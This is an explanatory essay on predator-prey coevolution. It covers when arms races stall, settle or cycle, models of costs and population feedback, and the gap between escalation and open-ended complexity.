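# Predator-prey coevolution without arms races: when escalation stops, and what that means for open-ended complexity

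## The arms-race idea and the other ways coevolution can go

Predators and their prey evolve in response to each other. Where foxes hunt hares, faster hares tend to leave more young, and once the hares are faster, faster foxes do better too. Biologists have long expected this to push both sides towards more extreme weapons and defences, and some have treated it as a reason why living things became complex. Such escalation does happen, but coevolution can also stall, meaning that it produces no net escalation. The species may settle into stable traits, cycle through the same ones, or keep changing for a very long time without becoming more extreme. A stall needs as much explaining as an arms race does.

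Coevolution is evolution in which two or more species each change in response to change in the other. The definition usually cited comes from a 1980 essay by the ecologist Daniel Janzen, which required one population to evolve in response to a trait of a second, and the second to then evolve in response to that change. Yoder (2025), in *Don't ask "when is it coevolution?" — ask "how?"*, traces how biologists later adopted a stricter standard, under which adaptation must be specific to one pair of species, reciprocal, and simultaneous. Reciprocal selection, which two species exert on each other at the same time, drives coevolution in this strict sense. If foxes find so many rabbits that the speed of hares no longer matters to them, reciprocal selection between foxes and hares stops, and so does their coevolution, though hares may keep evolving under pressure from foxes.

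Reciprocal selection is hard to document in the wild because a researcher has to relate a trait to survival or reproduction in both species, and then show that the interaction between them is the cause. Shelled molluscs and their predators, a textbook example, still lack such measurements, according to Yoder. Milkweeds and monarch butterflies also lacked them until recently. A 2005 study measured selection on the plant's toxins, but nobody measured selection on the butterfly's ability to cope with them until 16 years later. These species may still have coevolved, but a thick shell and a strong claw are not enough to show that an arms race took place.

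### Arms races and how they end

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) is the classic statement of the arms-race argument. An adaptation in predators changes the selection on prey, the prey evolve a counter-adaptation, and if this continues on both sides, the result may be an "unstable runaway escalation". An arms race, or escalation, is therefore one kind of coevolution, in which the traits of both sides keep moving in one direction, such as toward more toxin in the prey and more resistance in the predator.

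Wadhawan (2013), in *101 evolutionary arms races and life*, quotes the core of an argument for why evolution might have a direction. A change in climate also causes a species to evolve, but the next change is as likely to reverse the first as to continue it, so a lineage that tracked only the climate would evolve in no consistent direction. Other lineages, unlike the climate, can evolve in response. Foxes may well get faster because hares did, whereas winters do not get colder because hares have grown thicker fur.

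Dawkins and Krebs pointed out that one side of an arms race may out-evolve the other if it is under stronger selection, which they called the life-dinner principle. They also thought that arms races might help explain a puzzle about cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. The hosts are very good at spotting a cuckoo's egg but very bad at spotting the chick that hatches from it.

If prey improve as fast as predators do, an arms race leaves predators no more successful than before. The improvement should show when predators meet prey from another era. Dawkins and Krebs illustrate this with a thought experiment, which Miconi (2007) quotes in *The Road to Everywhere*. Modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than predators of the Eocene, some 34 to 56 million years ago, were at catching theirs. But modern predators might massacre Eocene prey, while an Eocene predator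 chasing modern prey would be like a Spitfire chasing a jet.

People who borrow the arms-race idea sometimes leave out the last part of the 1979 paper, where Dawkins and Krebs considered how races end. They listed four possibilities:

- One lineage drives the other to extinction.
- One side reaches its optimum and thereby keeps the other from reaching its own. Hares might already run as fast as it pays a hare to run, at a speed that leaves the foxes permanently hungrier than they would be if they could do better.
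- Both sides reach a mutual local optimum, a pair of traits from which no small change would help either. Their example was flowers and bees, which are partners and not enemies, but nothing in the logic requires friendship. A pair of trait values at which selection no longer moves either species is an evolutionary equilibrium.
- The race has no stable end, and the two sides cycle continuously.

Extinction ends the relationship between predator and prey. At either kind of optimum, the two stop changing, while in cycling they keep changing but without a lasting direction. Escalation happens on the way to one of these outcomes. The argument alone does not determine how long it lasts, and it could last a very long time. Dawkins and Krebs also said explicitly that they were not suggesting that most evolutionary change comes from arms races.

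### The Red Queen

A second idea from the same decade often travels with the first. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen compiled the durations of 25,000 taxonomic groups, as the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life recounts in *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, and argued that within a group the rate of extinction stays constant over very long intervals. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the pattern as exponential decay. Of N₀ species alive at the start, the number left after time t is

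N(t) = N₀ e^(−λt),

where λ is the extinction rate. Half of them are gone after ln 2/λ. If λ were 0.1 per million years, half would disappear in about 6.9 million years, and half of the remainder in the next 6.9 million.

This is odd if adaptation makes species better at surviving, because a lineage that has been adapting for a long time should then be safer than a new one. Van Valen's explanation was that a species' competitors adapt too. Every improvement in one species worsens the surroundings of others, so each must keep evolving to hold its position, like the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Researchers soon disputed whether extinction is constant, and Solé notes both exceptions and well-preserved groups that seem to fit. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) critically re-examined the explanation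 itself, the idea that species must adapt continuously to one another or be driven to extinction.

Even if Van Valen was right, it would follow only that species evolve continually, not that they evolve in any particular direction. A prey population whose average colour goes from pale to dark and back every hundred generations never stops evolving, but after ten thousand generations it looks as it did at the start. Solé quotes Van Valen's description of the process as a "self-perpetuating fluctuation", which hardly suggests a sustained trend. But the hypothesis does not rule one out. Miconi points out that for Van Valen staying in the same place meant staying alive, and a species can do that while its legs get longer and longer. Evidence of continual evolution is therefore not evidence of directional evolution.

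The term "Red Queen" can be confusing because it has a broad and a narrow meaning. Broadly, Red Queen dynamics means any continual evolution that leaves each side no better off against the other, whether through arms races or cycles. The literature on parasites often uses the term more narrowly. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* (2014), for instance, reserves it for gene variants that rise and fall in cycles, and contrasts it with arms races, in which one advantageous mutation after another sweeps through the population. A clearer name for the narrower phenomenon is fluctuating selection, which favours different types at different times with no lasting trend.

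### Two kinds of contest

Whether coevolution takes a direction depends largely on what it takes to win an encounter. In a chase over open ground the faster animal wins, and more speed always helps in the chase itself. This is a trait-difference interaction, in which the larger trait value wins. A cuckoo's egg, by contrast, passes in another bird's nest if it looks enough like the host's eggs. This is a trait-matching interaction, and the host can escape by changing its eggs in either direction, laying bluer ones or browner ones. Nuismer, Ridenhour and Oswald (2007) drew this distinction in *Antagonistic Coevolution Mediated by Phenotypic Differences Between Quantitative Traits*, using cuckoos as their case of matching, and noted that many interactions work by difference instead.

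The mathematics is simple enough to show why this matters. Let x be the speed of a predator and y the speed of its prey. Week and Nuismer (2021), in *Coevolutionary Arms Races and the Conditions for the Maintenance of Mutualism*, use a bigger-is-better model in which the fitness of an individual of the first species is proportional to exp(B(x − y)), where B measures how strongly the encounter affects fitness. The second species has the same formula with x and y swapped. From this they derive the rate at which the average of x changes:

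dx̄/dt = G·B,

where G is the heritable variation in the trait. Neither x nor y appears on the right-hand side. The average climbs at a constant rate for ever, and so does the opponent's. Curiously, in this version each side would climb just as fast if the other stood still, so the purest mathematical arms race involves no responding at all. (With strong selection and a more realistic curve, the opponent's trait does matter.) The model also leaves out anything that might make a larger trait a bad idea, and Week and Nuismer are clear that the endless growth holds only while no outside selection checks it.

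In *Coevolution-induced stabilizing and destabilizing selection shapes species richness in clade co-diversification*, Zeng and Hembry model matching by making the effect of an encounter proportional to exp(−α(x − y)²), where x and y are the two species' traits and α sets how closely they must match. Because the difference is squared, a host whose eggs differ from the cuckoo's by a given amount is equally safe whichever way they differ. When the cuckoo catches up from one side, the host can therefore evolve back the way it came. Matching doesn't favour extreme traits, so the chase can go on indefinitely within a modest range of colours.

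Real interactions do not always fit into one class. Speed decides a chase in the open, but if the prey can dodge left or right, the predator also has to guess which way it will go, which is a matching problem.

### How to tell a race from a cycle

The comparison between the Spitfire and the jet suggests a time-shift test, in which individuals of one generation are pitted against opponents from earlier or later generations. Extinct animals can't be tested this way, but many microbes survive freezing and thawing, so a laboratory can store samples of a population at intervals and later test its members against enemies from their past and future.

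Suppose this were possible with predators and prey in three different worlds. The numbers below are invented, and each is the percentage of chases that the predators win.

| Predators | Prey of generation 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating world, generation 200 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Escalating world, generation 300 | 95 | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
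| Cycling world, generation 200 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Cycling world, generation 300 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Unchanging world, either generation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When predators and prey from the same generation compete, 200 against 200 or 300 against 300, the predators win half the contests in every world. Someone who only watched living animals hunt therefore could not tell a fast arms race from a standstill. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* (2015) raises this problem for bacteria and the viruses that infect them, since each new adaptation cancels the last and the win rate stays flat.

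In the rows for generation 300, the predators in the escalating world do very well against ancient prey and steadily worse as the prey get more modern. In the cycling world, they do best against prey from generation 200, a hundred generations earlier, and badly against prey from generation 400. They do equally badly against prey from generation 0, because by generation 400 the prey have evolved back to what they were at generation 0.

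Too few time points can make a cycle look like an arms race. With only the prey from generations 200, 300 and 400, the escalating predators score 65, 50 and 35, and the cycling predators score 80, 50 and 20. Both series fall, and the cycling one falls more steeply, so it looks like the more intense race. Only tests against older prey reveal the cycle, which is why *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (2015) stresses the need for several past time points. *Co‐evolutionary dynamics between a defensive microbe and a pathogen* (2016) reports a real example, in which the bacterium *Enterococcus faecalis* evolved alongside *Staphylococcus aureus*, a pathogen it suppresses. *E. faecalis* samples from the eighth transfer suppressed the pathogen better than samples from the fifth, as expected in an arms race. But samples from the fourth transfer also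 did better than those from the fifth, which a steady race should not produce.

### Better against whom?

The table also shows why "progress" is ambiguous in coevolution. Miconi distinguishes three meanings, which differ in the opponents used to compare newer individuals with their ancestors.

Local progress is improvement against current opponents. Against prey of generation 300, the newer predators beat the older ones by 50 to 35 in the escalating world and by 50 to 20 in the cycling world. Both worlds show local progress, and the cycling world shows more of it despite making no lasting progress. Natural selection directly produces only local progress, because an animal's survival depends on the enemies it meets.

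Historical progress is improvement against the opponents met so far. Averaged over prey of generations 0 to 300, the predators' score rises from 57.5 to 72.5 in the escalating world. In the cycling world it is 50 before and 50 after. (An average is a lenient measure. Miconi suggests that a strict reading of Dawkins and Krebs would require the newer predators to beat every opponent their ancestors could beat, and then some.)

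Global progress is improvement against opponents in general, including ones that have never existed, so nobody can test it completely. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a study of simulated robots, estimates it by using opponents from separate evolutionary runs, and treats performance against opponents from future generations as a further indication. Historical progress does not guarantee global progress, because a lineage may just get better at exploiting a weakness that all its past opponents shared.

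Intransitivity allows local progress without long-term progress. A relation is intransitive when it works like rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, describe a version for two species. Predators use strategy A, which works against prey strategy B. The prey switch to C, which defeats A, and the predators switch to D, which defeats C. But B works against D, so the prey return to B, and the predators then return to A. Each switch is an improvement against the current opponent, but after four switches both species are back to their original strategies.

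### Stronger is not the same as more complex

Even an arms race with all three kinds of progress might not produce anything more complex than what it started with. Complexity here means how many parts an organism or program has, how many informed decisions it makes, or how many facts about its environment it stores. These counts do not always rise together (a parasite could lose organs while gaining genes for evading its host), so a claim about complexity means little without a stated measure.

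By any of these measures, a longer leg is no more complex than a short one, because it has the same bones and joints and running faster on it takes no new decision. A shell twice as thick contains more material but no new kind of part. Escalation in such traits increases a quantity that was already there. A race could add complexity if the easy increases ran out and the next advantage came from something new, such as a sense organ that detects the predator earlier or a rule for when to freeze and when to bolt. But that is a further hypothesis, which doesn't follow from the arms-race argument. Miconi makes this point in a footnote criticizing roboticists who had written as if arms races and rising complexity went together. According to Miconi, the concept of an arms race implies that the lineages become more efficient against each other, and implies nothing about complexity. McShea and Brandon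 (2010), in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, also treat adaptation and complexity as separate things to explain, and credit natural selection with adaptation.

Open-endedness, the capacity of an evolving system to keep producing new and more complex forms without settling, requires more than an arms race. Shells that thickened for ten million years would be an arms race but would not be open-ended. Neither would a strategy chase, in which populations move among different behaviours of similar complexity, however long it lasted. Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated predators and prey that made global progress over many generations. The evolved behaviour became more complex overall, but some of the gains in performance came without any gain in complexity.

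## Models of costs and numbers: why investment in attack and defence can settle

In the bigger-is-better model, two traits increase forever because nothing in the model limits them. It leaves out any drawbacks of a hare's speed, as well as the numbers of hares and foxes. In 1986 and in later work, the ecologist Peter Abrams argued that both omissions matter. Muscle, venom and vigilance take food and time that an animal could have devoted to offspring. Better defences also change how many prey there are, and so change what a predator gains from better weapons. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, list this effect on numbers among the criticisms of arms-race reasoning. If defence makes prey more common, predators meet them more often, which may make up for the attacks that fail.

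### Predators that don't respond

A small model shows how far this can go. Suppose that each predator invests an amount v in attack, which gives it a capture rate a(v) against undefended prey. The prey invest an amount u in defence, which multiplies the capture rate by a factor g(u) that falls from 1 towards 0 as u rises. If there are N prey, a predator catches a(v)·g(u)·N of them per unit of time. Each catch yields e new predators, predators die at rate d, and their investment costs them c(v). The predator population then grows, per head, at the rate

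e·a(v)·g(u)·N − d − c(v).

Suppose, ignoring the cost for now, that d and e are both 0.1 and the capture rate, with defence included, is 0.02. A predator has to catch one prey per unit of time to replace itself, and it does so when there are 50 prey. If the prey then evolve a defence that halves the capture rate to 0.01, each predator at first catches only half a prey per unit of time. Predator numbers fall, and the prey multiply until their number has doubled to 100 and each remaining predator again catches one per unit of time.

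With the cost put back, a mutant predator that invests slightly more gains e·a′·g·N in births, where a′ is the extra capture rate per unit of investment, and pays c′, the extra cost per unit. Selection stops moving v when the gain equals the cost:

e·a′·g·N = c′.

But a predator population of constant size also satisfies e·a·g·N = d + c. Dividing one equation by the other removes e, g and N together, and leaves

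(a′/a)(d + c) = c′.

Prey defence does not appear in this equation, so the predator's best investment is the same whether the prey are helpless or nearly uncatchable. For example, if a(v) = 0.02√v and c(v) = 0.1v, the best v is 1. With undefended prey, the populations balance at 100 prey. If defence halves the capture rate, they balance at 200, and the best v is still 1.

Until the prey multiply, selection favours predators that invest less in attack than before, the opposite of an arms race. Just after the defence evolves, there are still only 100 prey, and extra attack brings in half as much as before for the same cost. The best investment therefore drops from 1 to 0.25, and returns to 1 only as the prey become more common.

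Prey can respond to better predators, however. Suppose the prey population grows, per head, at the rate r − kN − a·g·P, where r is the growth rate in an empty habitat, k measures crowding and P is the number of predators. With r = 1 and k = 0.005, in the version without costs to the predator, a capture rate of 0.01 leaves 100 prey, and crowding and predation each reduce their growth rate by 0.5. If the capture rate doubles, only 50 prey remain. Crowding then reduces the growth rate by 0.25 and predation by 0.75, even though the number of predators has fallen from 50 to about 38. A defence that blocks a tenth of attacks now adds 0.075 to the growth rate instead of 0.05, so prey can benefit from investing more in it.

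In this model, therefore, better predators select for better prey but not the reverse, so there is no arms race, which needs both responses. If predators kept the prey so scarce that crowding was negligible, the prey would stop responding too, because at equilibrium predation would have to cancel nearly all of r however good the predators were.

### What the result depends on

Better defence leaves the predator's best investment in attack unchanged only if prey numbers are free to adjust and the two populations reach a steady balance. If disease, for example, held prey numbers fixed, better defence would lower the predator's best investment, because each unit of attack would permanently bring in less food. If the populations boom and crash, the equation for a constant population no longer applies at any given moment, and predators may evolve better attack in response to better defence. A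 limit on how fast a predator can eat doesn't change the result, as long as defended prey take no longer to eat than undefended prey.

The most questionable assumption is that defence reduces every predator's catch by the same fraction. This might be about right for camouflage that halves the number of prey any predator notices, fast or slow. It is wrong for a chase, where a small increase in the prey's speed lets it escape a slow predator but makes little difference against a very fast one.

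A trait-difference interaction usually restores the predator's response. Let the capture rate be proportional to

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(v − u))),

an S-shaped curve that depends on the predator's lead, v − u. The quantity a′/a in the equation for the best investment then equals 1 − p. When predator and prey are level, it is 0.5, which means that a small gain in speed raises the catch at a rate of 50 per cent per unit. When the prey are one unit ahead it is 0.73. Falling behind makes further investment more valuable to the predator, and better prey now do select for better predators.

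Fitness can depend on the difference between two species' traits without either trait affecting how fast the other evolves. This happens in Week and Nuismer's model, where fitness is proportional to exp(B(x − y)). That equals exp(Bx) multiplied by exp(−By), so a given change in one trait multiplies fitness by the same factor whatever the value of the other.

Predators can also respond to poisonous prey by evolving resistance. *Coevolution and the Effects of Climate Change on Interacting Species* (Northfield and Ives, 2013) includes a predator-prey model in which the attack rate falls with the prey's defence multiplied by the predator's susceptibility to it. Resistance is therefore useless against undefended prey and more useful the better defended they are. Defence slows the prey's reproduction, and resistance raises the predator's mortality. Northfield and Ives found that this kind of coevolution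 dampens the effect of a changing climate on population size, through the same feedback between traits and numbers. However, they chose parameter values that give stable equilibria, so their simulations cannot show how often traits would settle.

### Costs when both sides respond

Even if predators and prey respond to each other, trade-offs can stop escalation. In *Evolutionary Diversification of Prey and Predator Species Facilitated by Asymmetric Interactions*, Zu, Wang and Huang (2016) combined an S-shaped trait-difference curve with trade-offs in which better defence slows the prey's growth and better attack raises the predator's death rate. Coevolution can halt at a pair of traits where a small further investment would bring each species as much harm as benefit.

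The two species settle at such a pair only if selection leads them towards it from nearby and, once they are there, no mutant with a slightly different trait can spread. Whether these conditions hold depends on the shapes of the cost curves, how steeply the outcome of an encounter changes with the difference in traits, and how many predators and prey there are.

In one simulation by Zu and colleagues, which scored traits from 0 to 1, the prey's defence rose slightly, from 0.3 towards 0.41, while the predators' attack fell by more than half, from 0.8 towards 0.37. The predators then split into two types, and the better-armed one eventually died out, probably because its weapons cost too much. When Zu and colleagues made the curve somewhat steeper, both species settled at a stable equilibrium, and when they made it steeper still, the traits cycled.

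*Disentangling eco-evolutionary dynamics of predator-prey coevolution* (van Velzen and Gaedke, 2017) reports simulations in which the ratio of attack costs to defence costs had more influence overall than their absolute size. When attack was much costlier than defence, the predators could not catch enough to live on and went extinct. When attack was somewhat less costly than defence, traits and populations usually cycled. When both were very costly, predator and prey coexisted at a stable equilibrium.

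So rising costs limit both traits, but the traits may keep changing below that limit. The limit can also rise. In the earlier example, halving the cost of each unit of attack would double the predator's best investment, from 1 to 2. A mutation that let muscle run on less energy could therefore restart escalation between two species long after it had stopped. The models also assume the costs, and only measurements can show whether, for instance, resisting a toxin has a large cost for a snake.

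### How many defences are worth having

Faster legs improve an existing trait, but bacteria can add new defence systems against the viruses that infect them, and viruses can add ways around each one. This race could produce complexity, if complexity means the number of such systems. Ispolatov, Lekontseva and Severinov (2025), in *The number of immune defense and counter-defense systems*, asked whether that number could rise indefinitely.

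In the basic version of their model, each defence cuts infections by 30 per cent and slows the cell's growth by 10 per cent. Each counter-defence cancels one defence and slows the virus's reproduction by 10 per cent. Cells without defences would grow at a rate of 10 in the model's units, but infection reduces this by 8 once the populations have balanced. A first defence prevents 30 per cent of that loss, so the cell gains 2.4 and loses 1 through slower growth. The viruses then evolve a counter-defence, and the next round begins.

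Once each side has six systems, the cells' growth rate has fallen to 5.3. The viruses, slowed by their own six systems, can persist only where cells are plentiful. Crowding therefore limits the cells more than before, and infection takes away only about 1.6 of their growth rate. A seventh defence would reduce that loss by 0.47 but lower the growth rate by 0.53, so it doesn't spread. The race stops because each new defence slows the cells' growth and also becomes less useful as the viruses become rarer.

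Ispolatov and colleagues varied the cost, keeping it the same for cells and viruses, and the protection that each defence gives:

| Cost of each system | Infections blocked by each defence | Most defences sustained |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 14 |
| 10% | 30% | 6 |
| 15% | 30% | 3 |
| 15% | 50% | 4 |

They conclude that the limit is of the order of ten and depends only weakly on costs. The table doesn't support the claim of weak dependence. Cutting the cost to a third raises the limit from 3 to 14, and their formula implies that the limit grows roughly in inverse proportion to the cost, so it would be very high if defences cost almost nothing.

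The limit was lower when each counter-defence worked against only one defence. With costs that add up instead of compounding, the limit fell from 4 to 2, because some of the viruses a cell meets will already carry the counter to any defence it adds. Real bacteria and their relatives typically carry five or six defence systems, out of a known total about ten times as large. This fits the model, but the parameter values were illustrative, so the match is weak evidence. The model assumes that all cells and viruses mix freely, whereas separate populations could accumulate different sets of defences. A limit on how many defences a cell carries at once would also not prevent it from swapping old ones for new.

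### Life, dinner and rare enemies

The life-dinner principle of Dawkins and Krebs holds that selection should be stronger on prey than on predators, which should put prey ahead. A hare that loses a chase dies, but a fox that loses one misses a meal and may well breed before it starves. Dawkins later described an opposing effect, the rare-enemy principle. If foxes are rare, many hares seldom meet one, but every fox has to catch prey throughout its life.

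McLean and colleagues put both principles into one model. There are Nx prey and Ny predators, and both numbers stay constant. Each predator makes a attacks per unit of time (a plain number here, no longer a function of investment), and a proportion p of the attacks succeed. An individual prey animal is therefore killed at the rate apNy/Nx, and dies of other causes at the rate μx. Predators die of causes unrelated to hunting success at the rate μy, and starve at the rate b/(ap), where b measures how sensitive they are to failure. Fitness is expected lifespan, which is 1 divided by the total death rate:

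prey: 1/(μx + apNy/Nx)

predators: 1/(μy + b/(ap)).

The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in p, downwards for prey and upwards for predators. Differentiating gives a simple answer for both species: the strength of selection is 1/p multiplied by the share of deaths that the hunt causes. For prey that means the share of deaths from being caught, and for predators the share from starvation. Selection is stronger on prey when the prey's share is larger, which works out as

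b < (ap)² (Ny/Nx)(μy/μx).

Suppose that each predator attacks once per unit of time and succeeds half the time, that there are ten prey per predator, and that other causes kill both species at the same rate. The threshold for b is then 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.025. At that value, predators starve at a rate of 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, which is also the rate at which each prey animal is caught. If predators are more sensitive to failure than this, selection is stronger on them than on prey, even though a failed attack never kills a predator outright. With a hundred prey per predator, the threshold falls to 0.0025. The life-dinner principle therefore holds most easily when predators are common relative to their prey, which they are not in most food chains.

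If the hunt caused every death in both species, both shares would be 100 per cent and selection would be equally strong on both, however well predators coped with hunger. Predators that cope well with hunger already live longer, so an individual needs a larger absolute gain in lifespan to have the same relative advantage over the others.

A second model follows running speed itself. Speeds vary around each species' average with a standard deviation of 1, and the faster animal wins the chase. Selection on speed is strongest when the two averages are equal, and weakens for both species as the averages differ more. If predators are on average three standard deviations faster than prey, they win about 98 per cent of chases, and a little extra speed on either side changes that percentage only about a tenth as much as it would if the averages were equal.

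McLean and colleagues found that the gap often stabilizes, which holds the capture rate at an intermediate value. This value is above one half if prey greatly outnumber predators, and below one half otherwise. Predators can evolve to win nearly every chase, because prey that rarely meet a predator are under little pressure to improve, even when every meeting is fatal. But the capture rate never evolves close to zero, because predators that fail so often are under intense selection to improve.

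When the capture rate is stable in this model, both species keep getting faster indefinitely. Their speeds increase at the same rate, so the gap between them stays constant. McLean and colleagues left out costs and changes in population size, the two things that could stop the speeds from increasing.

The models also make records of hunting success harder to interpret. *Predation Under Heat Stress* (2026) lists success rates of 29 per cent for lions, 28 per cent for leopards and 2.5 per cent for assassin bugs, compared with 85 per cent for ant-slayer spiders and at least 72 per cent for diving beetles. It takes the many low rates to confirm the life-dinner principle. But predators might also fail often because they break off attacks that could injure them, an explanation that McLean and colleagues credit to Humphreys and Ruxton. Nor does a low success rate mean that prey are evolving faster,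 since in the running model both species evolve at the same pace once the gap has settled.

McLean and colleagues also cite food-web research which found that the traits species use to feed typically evolve faster than those that make them vulnerable to being eaten. This fits poorly with the life-dinner principle. It also fits poorly with Abrams's argument, in which predators fail to respond, although hunting traits may evolve for reasons unrelated to prey defences.

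### A second kind of prey

Many predators eat several prey species. Abrams and Chen (2002), in *The effect of competition between prey species*, point out that a second prey species is likely to change the number of predators, and therefore how defence evolves in the first. The extra food may support more predators, which makes defence more valuable. But if the second species is hard to catch and crowds out easier prey, there may be fewer predators, which makes defence less valuable.

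Mougi (2010), in *Coevolution in a One Predator–Two Prey System*, simulated such an arrival in a model with costs and a trait-difference interaction. A predator and a resident prey species coevolved to an equilibrium, and then a second prey species invaded. If the invader began with much weaker defences than the resident, its defences declined further, because small improvements gave it almost no protection against a predator adapted to well-defended prey. If the invader's defences were close to the resident's and it arrived in small numbers, it evolved stronger defences and all three species coexisted stably.

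When the invader arrived with similar defences but in larger numbers, the resident's defence collapsed. As the well-defended invader became common, predation pressure on the resident fell, so the resident's defence no longer brought a net benefit. Mougi calls this a takeover of coevolution. It could happen even when the invader evolved more slowly than the resident and its defences were a greater burden. A takeover was more likely if the original predator and prey were already cycling, and with strong enough cycles it happened whatever defences the invader started with.

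In the introductory example of foxes that live on rabbits, the speed of hares stopped mattering to the foxes. In Mougi's model, the resident prey lose defences they had already evolved. The predator still faces a well-defended opponent, the invading prey, so a researcher who studied only the original pair would see the resident lose its defences and miss the species that had replaced it in the arms race. Population sizes become unstable after the takeover, partly because the resident can quickly evolve some defence again, which forces the predator to go back to eating the invader.

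## Models of cycling: how traits can change for ever and go nowhere

Costs limit how far attack and defence can rise, but in several of the models above the traits kept cycling below that limit. Some biologists doubted that this could go on for ever. Dieckmann (1997), in *The Dynamical Theory of Coevolution*, quotes a 1987 argument that endless coevolution requires traits that have no limit and that an animal can always use more of. Real traits have limits, so on this view predators and prey would eventually stop evolving unless an outside change, such as a shift in climate, disturbed them.

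### A model of body size

A model of body size provides a counterexample. Marrow, Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics of predator prey systems*, give each species one trait, its size on a scale from 0 to 1. Call it s₁ for the prey and s₂ for the predators. If the population densities are N and P, the two populations grow, per head, at these rates:

prey: r − α(s₁)·N − β(s₁, s₂)·P

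predators: e·β(s₁, s₂)·N − d.

As before, r is the prey's growth rate in an empty habitat, d is the predators' death rate, and e, here called the harvesting efficiency, converts captured prey into new predators. Crowding is now represented by α and the capture rate by β.

Size affects both crowding and capture. Crowding is

α(s₁) = 3 − 10s₁ + 10s₁²,

which is lowest at 0.5, so prey without predators would evolve to that size and stay there. The capture rate is

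β(s₁, s₂) = exp(−a² + 1.2ab − b²),

where a = (s₁ − 0.5)/0.22 and b = (s₂ − 0.5)/0.25. It peaks when both species have size 0.5. Larger predators are better at catching larger prey, so this is a trait-matching interaction, though a loose one: the best size for catching prey of size 0.6 is 0.57. Prey therefore face a conflict, because the size at which they suffer least from crowding is also the size at which they are easiest to catch.

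Marrow and colleagues set r to 0.5 and d to 0.05. If e is 0.11 and all animals have size 0.5, the populations balance at about 0.45 for the prey and 0.27 for the predators, in the model's units.

Now suppose that a mutant prey animal of size s₁′ is born. While mutants are rare they have no effect on N or P, so they multiply at the rate

r − α(s₁′)·N − β(s₁′, s₂)·P,

with the densities that the residents have set. Among residents of size 0.5, a mutant of size 0.55 loses 0.0114 through extra crowding but saves 0.0137 because predators catch it less often. It therefore spreads, and in this model a mutant that spreads usually replaces the residents.

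The selection derivative is the slope of the mutant's growth rate as its size moves away from the residents' size. If it is positive, slightly larger mutants spread, and if it is negative, slightly smaller ones do. Marrow and colleagues turn this into a speed of evolution:

ds₁/dt = ½·μ·σ²·N × (selection derivative),

where μ is the chance that a newborn is a mutant and σ² is the variance of the mutations' effects. Predators follow the same rule with their own values. The product ½μσ² is the evolutionary rate constant, and the relative speed of the two species will turn out to matter a great deal.

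On a plot of predator size (s₂) against prey size (s₁), the prey stop evolving along a curve where their selection derivative is zero. The predators stop along the straight line s₂ = 0.5 + 0.68(s₁ − 0.5). Each point where the curve and the line cross is a fixed point, or evolutionary equilibrium. When e is 0.11, they cross only where both sizes are 0.5.

### Safe from mutants, but out of reach

Biologists often looked for the endpoint of evolution by asking which traits no rare mutant could invade. Populations may not evolve towards such a trait, even though its name, an evolutionarily stable strategy, suggests that they will.

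An invented example with a single species shows why. Suppose that a mutant with trait m, among residents with trait s, multiplies at the rate (m − s)(2s − m). When the residents are at 0, this equals −m², so every mutant dies out. But when the residents are at 0.1, a mutant at 0.11 spreads and a mutant at 0.09 does not. The population keeps evolving away from 0, the only trait that no mutant can invade. Marrow and colleagues mention the name "Garden of Eden" for such a trait, because a population that leaves it will not evolve back.

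The opposite is also possible. If the rate is (m − s)(m − 2s), a population evolves towards 0 from either side, but once it is there, any mutant can invade. This can happen because resistance to invasion depends on how mutants do against residents already at the point, while attraction depends on which mutants win when the residents are somewhere else.

Knowing how each of two species would evolve if the other stood still may not be enough to predict whether the pair will return to a fixed point, where neither evolves, after a small disturbance. If one species chases while the other flees, and each would return to the point on its own, the pair returns however fast either evolves. If each would move away on its own, the pair moves away too. But if the predators would return and the prey would leave, the outcome can depend on which species evolves faster.

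### From a fixed point to a cycle

This last case arises in the body-size model when e is 0.11. Prey of size 0.5 are at the worst size for avoiding predators, and both larger and smaller mutants can spread. Near the fixed point, the two selection derivatives are approximately

prey: 2.2(s₁ − 0.5) − 6.0(s₂ − 0.5)

predators: 1.1(s₁ − 0.5) − 1.6(s₂ − 0.5).

Suppose the prey have reached 0.52 while the predators are still at 0.5. Selection favors larger prey, so the prey keep growing, and the predators start to grow after them. Once the predators pass about 0.507, large prey are no longer the hardest to catch, and selection starts to favor smaller prey. But the predators continue to grow, because the best predator size for prey of 0.52 is about 0.514. The prey shrink past 0.5 while the predators are still large, which makes small size an advantage, and the chase continues below 0.5.

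If the predators evolve very fast, they are always at the best size for the current prey, so we can replace (s₂ − 0.5) with 0.68(s₁ − 0.5). The prey's derivative then becomes about −1.9(s₁ − 0.5), which is negative when prey are larger than 0.5 and positive when they are smaller. Selection therefore pushes the prey back towards 0.5 whenever they move away from it, and both species settle there, even though larger or smaller mutant prey could still invade.

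When predators evolve more slowly, the prey have time to escape. Marrow and colleagues found that the two species' traits settled at a fixed point when the predators' rate constant was ten times the prey's. When the constants were equal, the traits went into a limit cycle, a closed loop that they approach from different starting points and then repeat. Given the derivatives and population densities above, the fixed point becomes unstable when the prey's rate constant exceeds about 0.44 of the predators'.

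The cycle requires neither outside disturbance nor a trait that can change without limit. New mutants repeatedly replace the residents, so the cycle involves more than the same few gene variants becoming common and rare in turn. The prey can therefore change a great deal over a long period and still return to their original size.

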